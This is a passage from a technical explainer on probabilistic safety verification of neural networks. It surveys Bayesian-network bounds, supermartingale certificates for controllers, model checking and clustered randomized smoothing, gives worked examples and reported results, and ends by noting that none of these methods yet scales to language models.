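Boxes work worst in large networks. With 1,000 weights, a box that reaches three standard deviations either side of every mean holds less than 8% of the probability, and Batten and colleagues note that covering the rest would take exponentially many boxes. They instead enlarge each box until the safety check fails, stretching it further in directions that appear harmless based on the gradient. While repeating the earlier experiments, they found an error in Wicker and colleagues' code that affected the calculated probabilities. The table gives their corrected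 results for networks that read handwritten digits. The last two columns show the average probability proved, in percent.

| Hidden layers × units | Approximate weights | Largest change to a pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Fixed boxes | Enlarged boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 100,000 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 58.4 |
| 1 × 512 | 400,000 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 37.3 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 1.9 million | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
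| 2 × 50, with wider noise | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 71.8 |

Enlarging the boxes more than doubled the proved probability for the first two networks, but neither method proved anything for the largest one, even against changes of a quarter of a brightness level. The first three networks were also barely random, with weight standard deviations of about 0.00001. With 100,000 weights, a box must extend about 4.5 standard deviations on either side of each weight's mean to contain half the probability, which is practical only if the standard deviations are tiny.

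### Using the probabilities of the noise

Passing every possible noise value through a network at once ignores how likely each value is. Suppose X is random and lies between 0 and 1, and the verifier needs an upper limit on the average of e^(−X). Using only the range gives a limit of 1, reached at X = 0. But e^(−x) never rises above the straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 0.37 at x = 1, so the average of e^(−X) is at most 1 − 0.63 × (the average of X). If X is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, cut off outside the range from 0 to 1, the average of X is 0.54 and the limit is 0.66, compared with a true average of 0.61 for e^(−X).

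*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with essentially this example. It gives a limit of 0.37, which is too low because the calculation omits how cutting off the Gaussian changes its mean. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's general theorem.

To apply the idea to a whole network, they choose a function λₖ for the values x at each layer k. Layer k then contributes at most the largest value of

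(average of λₖ₊₁ at the next layer, given x) − λₖ(x).

In any actual run, the λ terms cancel from one layer to the next, leaving the average that the verifier has to bound. The sum of the layers' separate maximums, with matching terms for the input and output, is therefore never below that average. The best choice of λ functions makes the bound exact, but finding it is as hard as the original problem. Berrada and colleagues mostly use linear functions and adjust their slopes using gradients to lower the bound.

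For the digit network with 128 units, Berrada and colleagues proved the average prediction correct on 77.2% of images at a budget of 0.025. They proved it for 67.0% with the simpler method of limiting every value, which was about 30 times as fast. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above, because the average prediction can be right even when some draws of the weights give wrong predictions. The running program can only estimate this average, as with a smoothed classifier's exact vote.

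They also tested networks with dropout at run time, the largest with 11.8 million units and half a million weights. Each network had to detect images from an unfamiliar collection, even when every value in an image could change by up to 0.001. The score was the chance that an unfamiliar image would be rated more suspicious than a familiar one. For the largest network, their method raised the guaranteed score from 0% to 29.5%, and the score under an actual attack was 67.4%. Guessing scores 50%, so the guarantee didn't prove that the detector was better than chance.

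The method requires noise with a limited range, so Berrada and colleagues cut off the Gaussian weights at three standard deviations. With 100,000 weights, a draw from the original distribution almost certainly has at least one weight outside that range, so the guarantee doesn't cover that draw. Running the network with the cut-off noise solves this, and it means redrawing about one weight in 370.

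### Controllers that have to stay safe indefinitely

A controller's output affects its next input, so a small chance of error at each step builds up over time. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues argue in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) that even a 99.9% guarantee is too weak for cars if millions are on the road. They therefore prove that a Bayesian controller never reaches an unsafe state, provided its weights stay within a certain range of their means.

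The proof needs a region of states that includes every starting state, excludes every unsafe state, and can't be left as long as the system's weights stay within a permitted range. A second network, without noise, learns to identify such a region. A solver then checks the three conditions. If it finds a violation, it adds the example to the training data, and the process repeats. Once the check succeeds, the running controller redraws any weight that falls outside the permitted range.

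With every weight random, this worked for balancing an inverted pendulum and for a collision-avoidance task with three state variables. Both proofs cover weights within 1.5 standard deviations of their mean, so the controller redraws the roughly 13% that fall outside that range. The pendulum took 15 minutes and the collision task less than four.

This proof doesn't use probabilities. It covers every sequence of weights within the range, even one chosen by an adversary, so the randomness neither weakens nor strengthens the guarantee. But the method assumes that the environment has no noise. Engineers can redraw extreme weights, but they can't limit disturbances such as gusts of wind in this way.

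### Certificates that allow for noise in the environment

When extreme events are possible but rare, a verifier can use a supermartingale certificate, a function V that gives every state a number measuring danger. To prove that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%, V has to meet four conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 in every starting state.
- It is at least 100 in every unsafe state.
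- It falls on average at each step, until the system reaches its target or V reaches 100.

Suppose the system stops as soon as V reaches 100, and let q be the chance that this ever happens. The average of V starts at no more than 1 and never rises. Runs that reach 100 contribute at least 100q to that average, so q can't exceed 1%. If V also falls by at least some fixed amount on average at each step, the system must eventually reach its target or a state where V is at least 100, because V can't be negative and so its average can't keep falling forever.

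For example, a robot starts at position 1 on a track with its target at position 0 and a cliff at position 6. At each step it moves one place, towards the target with probability 80% or towards the cliff with probability 20%. Let V = 3^(position − 1), which is 1 at the start and 243 at the cliff. Each step multiplies V by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8/3 ≈ 0.87 on average. The chance of falling off the cliff is therefore at most 1/243, or 0.41%, however long the robot takes.

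*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses one neural network as the controller and another as V. A verifier checks the conditions on a grid of states, with a safety margin that covers the gaps between grid points, and returns any violations for further training. For a noisy inverted pendulum, whose state is just an angle and a speed, the paper proves that the controller reaches its target safely with probability at least 92.1%. An extension of an earlier method proved a probability of at least 47.9%. Each network had two layers of 128 units, and the time limit was three hours.

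*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) extended neural certificates to systems that change continuously instead of in steps. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) then built the check into the training. The method divides the states into cells, calculates the worst possible violation in each cell, and trains V to reduce the total. The proof is complete when the total reaches zero. The table shows how the work grew with the number of variables in a test system, with a proved probability of 95% each time.

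| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The method of Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory at three variables. Kong and colleagues also trained a controller and its certificate together for a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move safely from near-hover to forward flight. The model has three state variables, and the process took 23 hours, again for a proved probability of 95%.

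For ten variables, a million randomly chosen states replaced the cells, and the calculation took about 90 seconds. The result is weaker because the conditions are shown, with near certainty, to hold everywhere except in a region covering at most 0.013% of the states. Nobody knows where that region is, and the reported safety probability of 99.9994% is valid only if the conditions hold there too. Even a region this small could matter if the system often passes through it.

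The controllers in these experiments are deterministic, and the noise comes from the environment. The same mathematics works when the controller chooses actions at random, because the average change in V can be taken over its choices as well as the noise. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) includes random policies in its theorems and shows that reinforcement learning can produce a certificate as a by-product. The method gives a reward of 1 for each step in a desired state and gives later rewards less weight. The expected total reward then rises on average as the system approaches such a state, so a constant minus that total falls on average, as a certificate must.

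This could help verify policies trained with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which must stay random for their robustness guarantee to hold. But so far the theorems cover only properties that hold with probability 1. The experiments used a grid world, where Abate and colleagues could calculate the expected rewards by solving equations. A learned estimate would contain errors, so it would still have to pass the certificate check.

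### Exact probabilities for systems with few states

If a system has a limited number of states, a program can calculate the probability of failure exactly, which is the task of probabilistic model checking. For a learned policy, the program first records the probability of each action in each state. It then writes one equation per state. For the robot on the track, if pᵢ is the chance of falling off the cliff from position i, then

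pᵢ = 0.8pᵢ₋₁ + 0.2pᵢ₊₁,

with p₀ = 0 and p₆ = 1. Solving the equations gives p₁ = 0.073%, about a sixth of the limit from the certificate. Abate and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker, to confirm their certificates independently.

The number of states limits this method. If each variable has 100 possible values, three variables give a million states and ten give 10²⁰. Storing one probability for each of those 10²⁰ states would take about 800 million terabytes. Rounding a continuous system to a grid also introduces an error at every step. Žikelić and colleagues note that the grid therefore has to grow with the length of time it covers, so these methods suit only fixed, limited periods.

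### Smoothing a predictor that is itself random

Some predictors are random because the future has several plausible outcomes. A model that predicts another car's path might give two likely paths, one where the car turns left and one where it waits. Ordinary smoothing averages them into a path that no driver would take.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps dissimilar outputs separate. The method runs the predictor on many noisy copies of the input and groups similar outputs into clusters. It discards the extreme values in each cluster and averages the rest. It then picks one cluster's average at random, with larger clusters more likely to be picked, so the smoothed predictor stays random.

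The guarantee builds on the smoothing theorem for images, which here limits how far the share of noisy predictions inside a given box can fall when the input moves. Figueiredo and colleagues combine these limits for all the clusters to get a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed prediction stays within a set of boxes, for every input within a given L2 distance of the original.

They tested the method on 200 situations from a driving simulator, in which a car went ahead only if the predicted chance that the other driver would wait was above 95%. Both cars went in 2.5% of cases with clustering, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with trimmed averaging, which discards extreme values. A car that always waited would score 0%, so these results alone don't show that the predictions were better. In one simulation of a small drone flying between obstacles, the original controller crashed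 on 36 of 100 flights, the one with trimmed averaging on 41 and the one with clustering on 10.

The guarantee covers each output of the drone's controller separately, so it doesn't limit the chance of a crash over a whole flight. It also requires the system to use the same clusters for every input within the certified distance. The algorithm builds its clusters around the input it receives, so if an attacker altered that input and the system built new clusters, the original certificate would no longer apply. Figueiredo and colleagues also note that the method needs many runs of the predictor, that the clusters have to fit into separate rectangular boxes, and that adding clusters can weaken the guarantee.

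### How large the verified systems are

Complete proofs that account for probability now exist for controllers with two to five state variables, though the five-variable system is an artificial benchmark. The tilt-rotor is the most realistic of these examples, but its three variables describe only part of an aircraft's motion. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), an overview of the field, describes an acute need for methods that scale to larger systems.

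Most useful guarantees for networks with random weights cover handwritten-digit classifiers with at most a few hundred thousand weights. Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for classifiers of full-size photographs, but there is a small chance that sampling error makes a guarantee wrong.

These methods are far from being able to verify language models. A model with 7 billion weights is more than 3,000 times as large as the digit network for which the box methods proved nothing. A proof also needs an exact definition of failure. Engineers can define a collision by the positions of two aircraft, but they have no comparable definition of a harmful reply.
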